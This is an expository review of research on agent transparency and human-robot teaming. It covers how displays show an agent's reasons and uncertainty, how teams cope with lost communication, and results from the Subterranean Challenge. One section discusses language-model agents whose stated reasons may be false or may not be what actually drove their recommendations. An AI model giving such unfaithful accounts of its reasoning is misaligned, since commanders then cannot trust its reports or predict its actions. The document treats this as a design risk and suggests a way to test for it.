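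Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the SAT model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Later experiments often use this model, which has three levels based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | What the display shows | Example from Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | "Send Engine 2 to help Engine 4 at the north wall." |
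| 2 | Its reasons, including the limits it has to work within | "Hydrant pressure has halved, so Engine 4 cannot hold the wall alone." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | "Without help, the fire will probably cross the alley within ten minutes. Smoke hides the roof, so it could be sooner." |

Endsley's levels describe a person's understanding, and a person has to notice a problem before foreseeing its consequences. SAT's levels describe what a display shows, so a display can skip one. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action (level 1) and the expected outcome (level 3) may be enough. At 238 words a minute, all three of Engine 4's messages take about 11 seconds to read, and those two take about eight.

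Chen and colleagues designed the model to help people accept an agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, not to make them trust agents more. If an agent's reasons reveal that it is unreliable, people should trust it less. An experiment on transparency therefore has to include some bad advice and count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

### Choosing between two plans

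In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. In three missions out of eight, Plan B was better because the agent had not taken something into account, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

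Each person completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and how much of the area they could cover. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure about, using see-through symbols and short sentences, such as one warning that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

The table uses figures from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review published by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The last column combines those figures, given that the agent was right in five out of eight missions.

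| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the agent's plans did little better than if they had always followed the agent, which would have been right 62.5% of the time. Seeing the agent's reasons helped people judge both good and bad advice. Seeing its uncertainty helped them reject bad advice but hardly affected how often they accepted good advice.

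A later review, *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), describes the effect of showing uncertainty in this experiment as minimal. That fits the figures for good advice, but not the rise from 67% to 81% for bad advice, which Bhaskara reports as statistically significant.

The extra information did not increase people's workload or the time they took to decide. But each planning trial lasted two minutes, so people had time to read everything. Rejecting the advice was also easier than it would be at a fire, because Plan B was always the right answer when Plan A was wrong. A commander who rightly refuses to send Engine 2 still has to find another way to save the alley, and might choose a worse one.

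The fullest display combined forecasts with uncertainty, so a follow-up experiment separated them. Everyone saw the agents' plans and reasons. Some displays added forecasts, and others added both forecasts and uncertainty. According to Cha and colleagues, people performed best when the display included uncertainty. However, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that the interface's usability ratings appeared to fall when it showed uncertainty.

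The researchers also redesigned the display to explain the source of each doubt. For example, it might show that nobody knew how long a search for a missing man would take, and that the agent had assumed he would be found quickly. This explanation is more useful than a see-through symbol because an operator who knows that the man left hours ago can correct the assumption.

### The convoy and the fog

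Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested the effect of showing people an agent's reasons. Each of the 60 participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching the vehicles' cameras for threats and answering messages from headquarters. Over three half-hour missions, the agent recommended 18 changes of route, six of which were wrong. Each of three groups of 20 participants saw a different kind of message from the agent.

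| What the agent's message contained | Bad recommendations accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| The recommendation | 3.25 (54%) |
| The recommendation and its reason, such as dense fog | 1.14 (19%) |
| The recommendation, its reason and the age of the report behind it | 2.65 (44%) |

The hazards were already on everyone's map, but the reason showed which one the recommendation depended on, so people knew which of headquarters' messages to compare it with. If the recommendation was to avoid fog and headquarters had said that the fog was gone, there was no longer any reason to change route. When no reason was given, six of the 20 people accepted all six bad recommendations.

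Adding the report's age undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think it made the situation more ambiguous. Knowing that a report of fog is four hours old isn't enough to tell whether it is out of date. This matters for a fire commander, whose map is full of old reports. A display might work better if it explained what the age implies, for example that fog usually clears within two hours, but the experiment did not test this.

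People's opinions were a poor guide to which message worked best. According to Bhaskara, the group that saw the reason without its age rated the system lowest for usability, and trusted it less than the group that also saw the age did. Yet that group made the fewest mistakes when the advice was bad.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave people information about the alternative route. This time, giving reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad advice. Reasons may therefore help most when people have little other information to judge a recommendation by.

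### When does uncertainty help?

The results for showing uncertainty were less encouraging when people only had to monitor an agent. Cha and colleagues describe experiments with a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Its display used a few icons that a soldier could read at a glance.

In one of these experiments, people's situation awareness improved when the display added the robot's forecasts to its goal and reasons. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than with the displays that had no forecasts. But they were not reliably worse than with forecasts and no uncertainty, so the experiment does not prove that showing uncertainty did harm. Trust followed the same pattern. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies of people supervising unmanned vehicles, also warns that showing uncertainty can reduce trust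 and usability.

The difference between the tasks may explain the mixed results. A doubt can help someone choosing between two plans to reject one, but it only adds reading for someone who is watching a robot and has no such choice to make. By this reasoning, Engine 4 should mention the smoke over the roof when it asks for help, because the commander may have another source who can see the roof. It doesn't need to mention the smoke in every routine update.

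How agents express their doubts also matters. Cha and colleagues point out that people judge very high and very low probabilities badly. A 95% chance of success looks close to 99%, but it means five times as many failures. In one experiment they cite, people were better at identifying icons as friendly or hostile when a blurred icon was the only sign of uncertainty than when the display also gave a probability.

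### Reasons that the commander cannot check

In both the planning and the convoy experiments, the person knew a fact that the agent had missed. The agent's reasons showed what its advice depended on, so the person could see what was wrong with it. At the fire, seeing the agent's reasons would help a commander who knows about the hospital reject a plan that ignores it.

Hydrant pressure is different because only the agent knows it. The commander learns of it from the agent's reason and can't easily check it. Cha and colleagues describe a version of the squad robot that sometimes misread what the soldiers were doing. If they got down to crawl under an obstacle, it might conclude that they were under fire. A soldier on the spot who saw this reason would recognise the mistake immediately, but a distant commander might believe the squad was under attack.

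The agent also has to choose which reasons to show. If ten facts support Engine 4's request and the commander is missing only one of them, a display that shows two at random has a 20% chance of including it. Showing the two that count most in the agent's calculation may be no better. The most important fact might be that the alley leads to the hospital, which the commander already knows.

An explanation can also make people accept more advice without helping them judge it. Suppose a persuasive but uninformative explanation had made people in the planning experiment 20 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. Their overall success rate would have risen from 68% to 73%, because most of the advice was good, but they would also have accepted 65% of the bad advice instead of 45%. The explanation would have done more harm than good if following a bad plan did more than about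 1.7 times as much damage as rejecting a good one.

Transparency may also help less when an agent does more of the work. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on automated plant control. Transparency improved people's performance in the two experiments where the automation controlled individual components, but not in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays.

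### Explanations against the clock

Neither main experiment tested people under time pressure, and Wright and colleagues paused the simulation while participants chose a route. But in an earlier route-planning experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people given more information spent longer at each checkpoint.

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) used a much faster task. In an online game, 180 people defended cities from missiles, with a new missile appearing every 1.3 to 1.7 seconds on average. About 30% of the missiles were harmless. Each player tried one of six visual aids, and the table compares their scores with their own scores without help. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many dangerous missiles a player hit and how many shots at harmless ones they avoided.

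| Visual aid | SAT level, according to the researchers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers showing which missiles to hit first | 1 | +0.05 |
| Different shapes for dangerous and harmless missiles | 1 | −0.04 |
| Squares whose size showed each missile's priority | 2 | +0.04 |
| Lines showing where missiles were heading | 2 | +0.04 |
| A graph of the team's performance | 3 | +0.01 |
| Lines showing the agent's planned order of targets | 3 | −0.08 |

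Daronnat and colleagues conclude that levels 1 and 2 gave the best support. But only one of the two level 1 aids helped, so the level alone does not predict the result. The labels are also debatable, since a line showing where a missile is heading is both an explanation of why it is dangerous and a forecast.

The clearest result is that players shown the agent's plan hit a smaller share of the dangerous missiles than players with four of the other five aids. An agent's plan is harder to use than a missile's path because the player has to follow the plan while also watching the missiles.

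In other rounds, an agent aimed for the players and was wrong 20% of the time. Players could take over when it made a mistake. Those who saw its plan took control for less time than those with three of the other aids. This could mean that the plan made them too willing to leave the agent alone, though time in control does not show how many mistakes they missed.

### When a language model writes the reasons

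The agent in the planning experiment sometimes gave bad advice, but Bhaskara notes that the information supporting it was always accurate. A language model's explanations aren't guaranteed to be accurate, because it generates them the same way as the rest of its text. A stated fact may be false, or it may be true but have had little to do with the recommendation.

At the fire, a factual error is the more urgent problem. If Engine 4's agent reports that the pressure has halved, the commander can act on the report as long as it is true, regardless of why the agent asked for help. A display can reduce the risk of error by showing the reading directly from the sensor beside the model's sentence.

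If the reason an agent gives did not drive its recommendation, it misleads the commander about what the agent will do later. The commander may expect the agent to stop asking for help once the pressure recovers, and be surprised when it keeps asking. Pochampally found a gap between how models judge an action and what they do, which gives some cause for concern, but that experiment did not compare the models' explanations with their decisions.

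A designer can make that comparison before a mission by rerunning the same situation with the stated fact changed. If the agent still asks for Engine 2 when the pressure is normal, the pressure was not essential to its decision. It may have contributed, though, because the agent could have had another reason that was enough on its own. The designer would need to vary several facts, separately and together, to find out which matter.

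### Showing the agents what the commander knows

An agent could better choose which reasons to show if it knew what the commander had already seen. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a designer's choices by combining three levels of transparency, similar to SAT's, with three time scales (an immediate action, a short-term plan or a long-term goal) and three main channels (sight, hearing or touch). A delivery drone that beeps as it descends uses sound to announce its current state and immediate action. A drilling robot might instead vibrate a worker's wearable device when it is ready to start.

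Li and colleagues organise the 27 combinations but do not test which work best, and their scheme is about messages from agents to people. They recommend that the system estimate what the person is aware of, for example by tracking their gaze, and adjust how much it explains. If the commander has not looked at Engine 4's street since the pressure fell, the display could put the pressure first. If the commander has just opened the pressure reading, the agent could leave it out and mention the smoke. Gaze is only a rough guide, because people can look at a number without taking it in.

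Bhaskara describes an earlier model by Lyons that gives this reverse direction a larger role. The robot and the human share an understanding of who is responsible for each task, and the robot shows what it has detected about the human's condition. If it detects fatigue, it can alert the person and suggest that it do more of the work. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2017) mentions an expanded version of SAT that includes "teamwork transparency".

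The time scales used by Li and colleagues could also apply to information about the commander. The interface could show Engine 4 that the commander has opened its report, that the next order will probably send it to Dock Street, or that the hospital no longer needs protection. The first takes only one bit, and it would have helped when Engine 4 could not tell whether the commander had missed its warning. The other two require the commander to enter a plan or a priority, which takes time. None of the experiments described here tested whether giving agents this kind of information improves a team's decisions.

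### What to show in ten seconds

With only ten seconds, the commander cannot read all of Engine 4's messages and still have time to think. Chen and colleagues would show only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Li and colleagues would show the agent's current state immediately and save forecasts for when the commander is less busy. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion, and the missile game did not test that combination either.

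An agent should first show the action it proposes, since the commander can't judge a reason without knowing what it is for. If there is a deadline, the agent should show that too. The deadline is a small part of the forecast, but the commander may learn from it that there are ten minutes to decide rather than ten seconds. This reasoning, rather than an experiment, supports including the deadline.

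The display should next show the fact behind the recommendation, because reasons improved people's choices in the planning experiment and led them to accept fewer bad recommendations in the first convoy experiment. If there is room, it should then name one doubt that could change the decision, because showing uncertainty helped people reject bad plans. The display can leave out the rest of the forecast and the agent's detailed plan until the commander asks for them.

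Engine 4's message would then be: "Send Engine 2 to the north wall within ten minutes. Hydrant pressure has halved. Smoke hides the roof." It takes about four and a half seconds to read, which leaves the commander more than five seconds to decide.

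## What happens when the connection is slow or broken?

Suppose messages take four minutes to arrive in either direction when Engine 4 asks for help "within ten minutes." The commander receives the request with six minutes left. Even if the commander responds at once, Engine 2 receives its order with only two minutes left. The commander may also think ten minutes remain, because the message doesn't include the time it was sent. Giving the deadline as a time of day would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't shorten the delay.

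The facts behind an order have to stay true from the moment one agent observes them until another agent acts. Suppose conditions on a street have a 5% chance of changing each minute. An order based on a ten-minute-old red square still matches conditions there 60% of the time if it arrives immediately, but only 46% of the time if it takes another five minutes to arrive.

A commander's intent usually remains valid after such changes. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point recommends that commanders prepare for radio failures by reducing their intent to the one action that matters most and the reason for it.

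### When silence has two meanings

In the pump example, the crew reports only a faulty pump, and silence means that the pump works. Now suppose that orders still get through but the channel loses each report with probability p. The crew still pays 2 to send a report. If the report is lost, the commander orders a direct attack with a faulty pump, which scores 0 instead of 6. The expected result is

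0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 − p) × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 8.8 − 1.2p

When p is two thirds, this comes to 8, which the commander could achieve with no reports, so on a worse channel the crew should stop reporting.

Silence also becomes weaker evidence that the pump is working. If each report has a probability p of getting lost, a commander who hears nothing should put the chance of a faulty pump at 0.2p ÷ (0.8 + 0.2p). This is zero when every report gets through, 11% when half get lost, and 20%, the commander's original estimate, when all get lost.

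The crew could send each report twice. If the channel loses the two copies independently, the second copy raises the expected result by 1.2 × p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.3. The average penalty for sending it is 0.4, so it is never worth sending. If the penalty per copy were 1 instead of 2, a second copy would be worthwhile when p is between about 21% and 79%. But if the crew is in a radio dead spot, both copies will probably be lost, and changing position or sending the report through another engine would work better.

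Another option is a *heartbeat*, a short automatic signal that an agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is still in contact. Software can watch for heartbeats, so the commander doesn't have to pay attention to them unless one is missed. A heartbeat wouldn't help in the example so far, because although the commander would know from a missed one that the link was down, the chance of a faulty pump would still be 20% and a direct attack would still be the best order.

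A heartbeat is more useful when the same problem can break both the pump and the radio. Suppose heat has knocked out the transmitters of 70% of crews with a faulty pump and 10% of crews with a good one, but all crews can still receive orders. When a crew's heartbeat stops, the chance that its pump is faulty is 64%, so the commander should call the second engine. If heartbeats carry no penalty, the expected result is about 8.5, compared with at most 8 without them.

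### A central commander or an auction

A team can also rely less on its link by letting agents divide up the work themselves. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) compared three ways to do this in a 40-second simulation where four defenders tried to keep two or four intruders out of a protected region. Every defender and intruder ran on the same small language model. A defender could chase an intruder, guard a station or scout for intruders that nobody had seen.

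In the first team, one defender acted as commander, and its model gave everyone a task once a second. The second team used an auction. Each defender scored every task it could do by taking the task's value and subtracting penalties for travel and other factors. Its language model could adjust the scores within narrow limits. The defenders exchanged these scores as bids. The highest bidder got the task, and the others went for their next-best option. In the third team, the defenders calculated bids the same way but didn't exchange them, so each took the task it had scored highest.

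| Team | Episodes in which an intruder got in | Change when messages were lost in bursts | Change when radios had a short range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central commander | 32% | +10 points | +18 points |
| Auction | 15% | 0 | −2 points |
| Independent agents | 29% | +8 points | +12 points |

The first column averages four conditions: a perfect network, two kinds of message loss, and short range. The other two columns show changes from the perfect network. In another condition, one defender reported false positions for an intruder. The auction team's rate rose by 5 points, its largest change in any condition, while the commander's rose by 12.

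The 17-point gap between the commander and the auction is fairly reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 24. The network's effects are much less certain. The commander's 10-point rise under burst loss could be due to chance, and the interval for the 18-point rise runs from 1 to 36.

Burst loss did more damage than scattered loss, although both removed 30% of exchanges on average. The defenders exchanged messages ten times a second, so losing one hardly mattered. The chance that a given link fails five times in a row is about 0.2% with scattered losses and about 5% with the burst settings in the simulation. A designer who knows only the average loss rate can therefore badly misjudge a network.

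With short-range radios, defenders received only 61% of the commander's orders that would have changed their tasks. An order could also arrive before the report that prompted it, and a defender told to chase an intruder it had never heard of stayed at its station until a report of the intruder reached it. In the auction, two or more defenders chose the same task in 27% of checks, compared with none on the perfect network. But a defender that was out of contact could still act on its own bids.

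Communication explains only part of the gap. Even on the perfect network, intruders got past the commander's team in 25% of episodes. The commander chose scouting for only 16 of more than 39,000 tasks. When Ullah and colleagues gave the commander a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate on the perfect network fell to 13%, close to the auction team's average. They didn't test the stronger commander with lost messages or short-range radios.

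The commander in this study was an AI with only a defender's sensors and its teammates' reports. The study therefore tests central control but not the value of a human's wider knowledge. Nothing in it corresponds to the human commander's knowledge about the hospital, which an auction would ignore unless somebody built it into the bids.

A human commander could do that by setting the value of each task before contact fails and letting the auction assign the tasks. The commander would have to choose sensible values. When Ullah and colleagues let the small language model reset most of the numbers in the bid formula, the auction team's breach rate rose from 15% to 53%.

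Central control has done better in other studies. Ullah and colleagues cite a comparison of four designs for robot teams, in which a central planner beat a decentralised team whose language models debated their plans. Hybrid designs did best, and the central planner scaled worst to larger teams. The robots had no opponents, and each model had full information about the environment. Another study they cite, covering 260 combinations of agents and systems, found that independent agents amplified errors more than centrally coordinated ones, and that the benefit of coordination depended on the task.

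These findings are compatible. A central planner has an advantage when it receives everyone's information and its orders reach them. Otherwise, agents need a way to settle conflicts without the planner, and a fixed rule may do this better than a debate. In the simulation, the auction team and the independent agents used the same model and bid formula, but intruders got past the independent agents about twice as often.

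### Planning when to be in contact

When radios work only at short range, robots can arrange to meet. Tian, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *MoRoCo*, designed a system for robots exploring an unknown building or cave. The robots in a team form a ring, and each meets its two neighbours in turn at an agreed time and place. At a meeting, the two robots:

1. combine their maps and whatever news they carry from other robots;
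2. check whether this news can still reach the operator within a set time limit, and schedule a trip back if it can't;
3. divide up the nearby unexplored places and agree on their next meeting.

Each pair tries to finish exploring as quickly as possible without breaking the time limit. This doesn't produce the best plan for the whole mission, because nobody knows the map or the operator's future requests in advance. Tian and colleagues prove that news will always reach the operator within the limit, but their proof relies on the robots' predicted travel times.

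A robot can learn more from a missed meeting than from ordinary silence. If its partner doesn't turn up, the robot waits for a fixed period, 30 or 60 seconds in one simulation, and then treats the partner as broken. The remaining robots rearrange the ring without that partner.

Occasional meetings are enough for sharing maps but not for live video or remote control, so the system changes its communication pattern to suit the request. Operators can change the time limit, mark areas to explore or avoid, ask to move, or ask for a live link to a particular robot. Robots can ask an operator to confirm something or take control, and one operator can ask for regular exchanges with another's team. For a live link, some robots leave the ring and stand in a line as relays while the rest keep exploring. The software chooses the relays that minimise the time needed to rearrange the ring plus a weighted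 amount for the longest journey any relay must make.

In simulations with one operator, four robots and a limit of 160 seconds, MoRoCo mapped all of three environments. Three earlier methods, which the researchers had to modify to meet the time limit, mapped between 19% and 72%. Without the operator's guidance, MoRoCo mapped 76% and 81% of the two smaller environments but only 33% of the largest. The operator's ability to move probably explains much of this difference. The robots travelled at up to one metre a second, so within the limit they could carry news at most about 160 metres, plus the distance covered by radio.

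Tian and colleagues also tested the system once in a real office, with four robots and two operators. The operators' information was never more than 287 seconds old, within the limit of 300 seconds. When an operator wanted to push a door open by remote control, two robots took up their relay positions in 27 seconds. The test shows that the system can work on real robots, but it did not compare the system with another method.

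### A limited budget for questions

MoRoCo limits how old an operator's information can get. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) instead limits how much each side can send and lets the robots learn what is worth sending. In its model, human operators at a base help robots that work on tasks with deadlines. An operator can control one robot at a time, which usually makes that robot faster and less likely to break down.

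Each robot has a limited budget for messages to the operators, and each operator has a separate one for messages to the robots. A question uses 32 of the robot's 192 bytes, leaving less room for routine reports. The operator's answer competes with higher-priority commands to other robots. Messages can arrive late or get lost, and a robot's question expires after 24 seconds. Every report keeps the time of the original observation, however many robots pass it on, so the recipient can tell how old the information is.

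The robots and simulated operators learn by trial and error to complete as much valuable work as possible on time. They receive small penalties for unfinished tasks and for conflicting or unsuitable assignments, but no reward for asking questions and no penalty for each byte they send. A question is therefore worth asking only if the answer helps them complete enough extra work to make up for the message it displaced.

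In one example, a robot plans a difficult task because an old report shows that an operator is free to help. When the help doesn't come, the robot asks and learns that the operator is busy with another robot. It switches to a task it can do alone, and the operator carries on without interruption.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with five others in simulations of up to 16 robots, six operators and 112 tasks. Their method scored lower than one of the others with the smallest team, but beat the best of them by about 10 percentage points with the largest. Its results barely changed as the share of blocked or delayed messages rose from 10% to 30%. A version that ignored which reports had arrived fell about 22 points behind under the worst conditions. Removing the ability to ask questions also lowered the score, and the drop grew as communication got worse.

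The operators in these tests were simulated. They had different skills and got tired, but they followed a policy learned together with the robots' policy. Real operators might answer more slowly or leave a robot waiting. The software would also need an estimate of their habits, which could be out of date.

Real missions can combine all of these problems. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) point out that planning methods have usually accounted for only simple communication limits, such as a fixed range or a time delay. They list planning under more realistic limits as an open research problem for military command.

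### What happened underground

Robot teams in the Subterranean Challenge could hardly avoid losing contact. In the final, each team had an hour to find 40 objects, including backpacks and dummies that represented survivors, in a course of tunnels, rooms and caves. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. The single human supervisor could submit only 45 reports, and each wrong guess used one up.

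Team CERBERUS's robots were always allowed to send a heartbeat, their status, their finds and map data. Only the robot the supervisor had selected could send video. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, each robot looked for objects with its onboard software and reported a find once it was confident enough. If it was out of range, it stored the report until contact returned.

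A CERBERUS robot that lost contact normally went back the way it came until it found a signal. The supervisor could also give it a time budget to explore out of range before returning. This makes silence easier to interpret, because if a robot has ten minutes, the supervisor has reason to worry after fifteen minutes but not after five.

Team CSIRO Data61 also scored 23 points and lost only because its last find came later. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team's robots travelled towards the base to deliver their data and could carry one another's. The robots combined repeated sightings of an object before reporting it, because their detectors raised many false alarms that would otherwise have overwhelmed the operator.

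Team MARBLE, which came third with 18 points, left even more to the robots. According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, the supervisor's job was to watch loosely and "make high-impact strategic decisions". The scores can't show which division of work was best, because the teams also had different robots and sensors.

During another team's earlier run, a power cut disconnected the operator from most of the robots and blacked out half of the base station's displays. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) reports that the robots' system was unaffected because it and its network ran mainly on batteries.

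### When human help was useful

The supervisors often helped by making a single decision that the robots then carried out, which required a working link. In a later run by the CTU-CRAS-NORLAB team, a robot asked for confirmation before going down a staircase, and then explored about 150 metres of the lower level by itself. CERBERUS had its supervisor decide where robots should drop radio relays, because it is hard to predict how signals travel underground. Supervisors also relied on the link to deal with faults that nobody had foreseen. In an earlier round, a CERBERUS robot kept receiving orders to return home because of a software bug. *CERBERUS* (2022) reports that the supervisor eventually stopped the automatic exploration and guided the robot from point to point.

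Team CERBERUS found that operator errors made up a significant share of the mistakes in its first two competition rounds, when the supervisor had to use several computers. The team then moved everything to one computer and relied more on the robots to find their own way. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* reports that Team Explorer had people remind its operator of tasks so that the operator could concentrate on the robots.

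Robinson and colleagues measured the operator's contribution in 12 half-hour searches on a test course in Brisbane. In six, an expert operator could direct the robots (usually three). In the other six, the robots explored on their own, although the operator still checked their finds. The teams with an active operator found 90 of 96 objects, and the robots exploring on their own found 81.

One pair of searches accounts for most of the difference. In that pair, a new obstacle had left only a narrow gap. The robots exploring alone got stuck and found seven objects, while the team with an operator's help got through and found 14. In the other five pairs, the two arrangements did almost equally well. The operators drove robots by hand for about two minutes per search on average. Most of the time, they gave robots tasks or marked areas to explore first.

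Directing the robots left operators less time to read the robots' reports. After a robot detected an object, operators took an average of about three and a half minutes to check and submit the find when they were also directing the robots, and about one minute and 40 seconds when they were only checking reports. They weren't trying to submit finds as fast as possible, and they always did the directed search first, so they had already seen the objects when they checked the second search's reports. But in a real rescue, a delay of almost two minutes could matter to a survivor.

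Both operators had about 100 hours of experience with the system but still sometimes misjudged the robots. One predicted that the robots' routes would leave too little time to cover the course, and was surprised when they finished. The same operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the robots and took control, which caused the robots to roll over and damage their hardware.

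Robinson and colleagues placed radio relays along the course before each of the 12 searches, so the results show how an operator can help when the link mostly works. If the robots had reached the narrow gap while out of contact, the operator could not have helped them through it.
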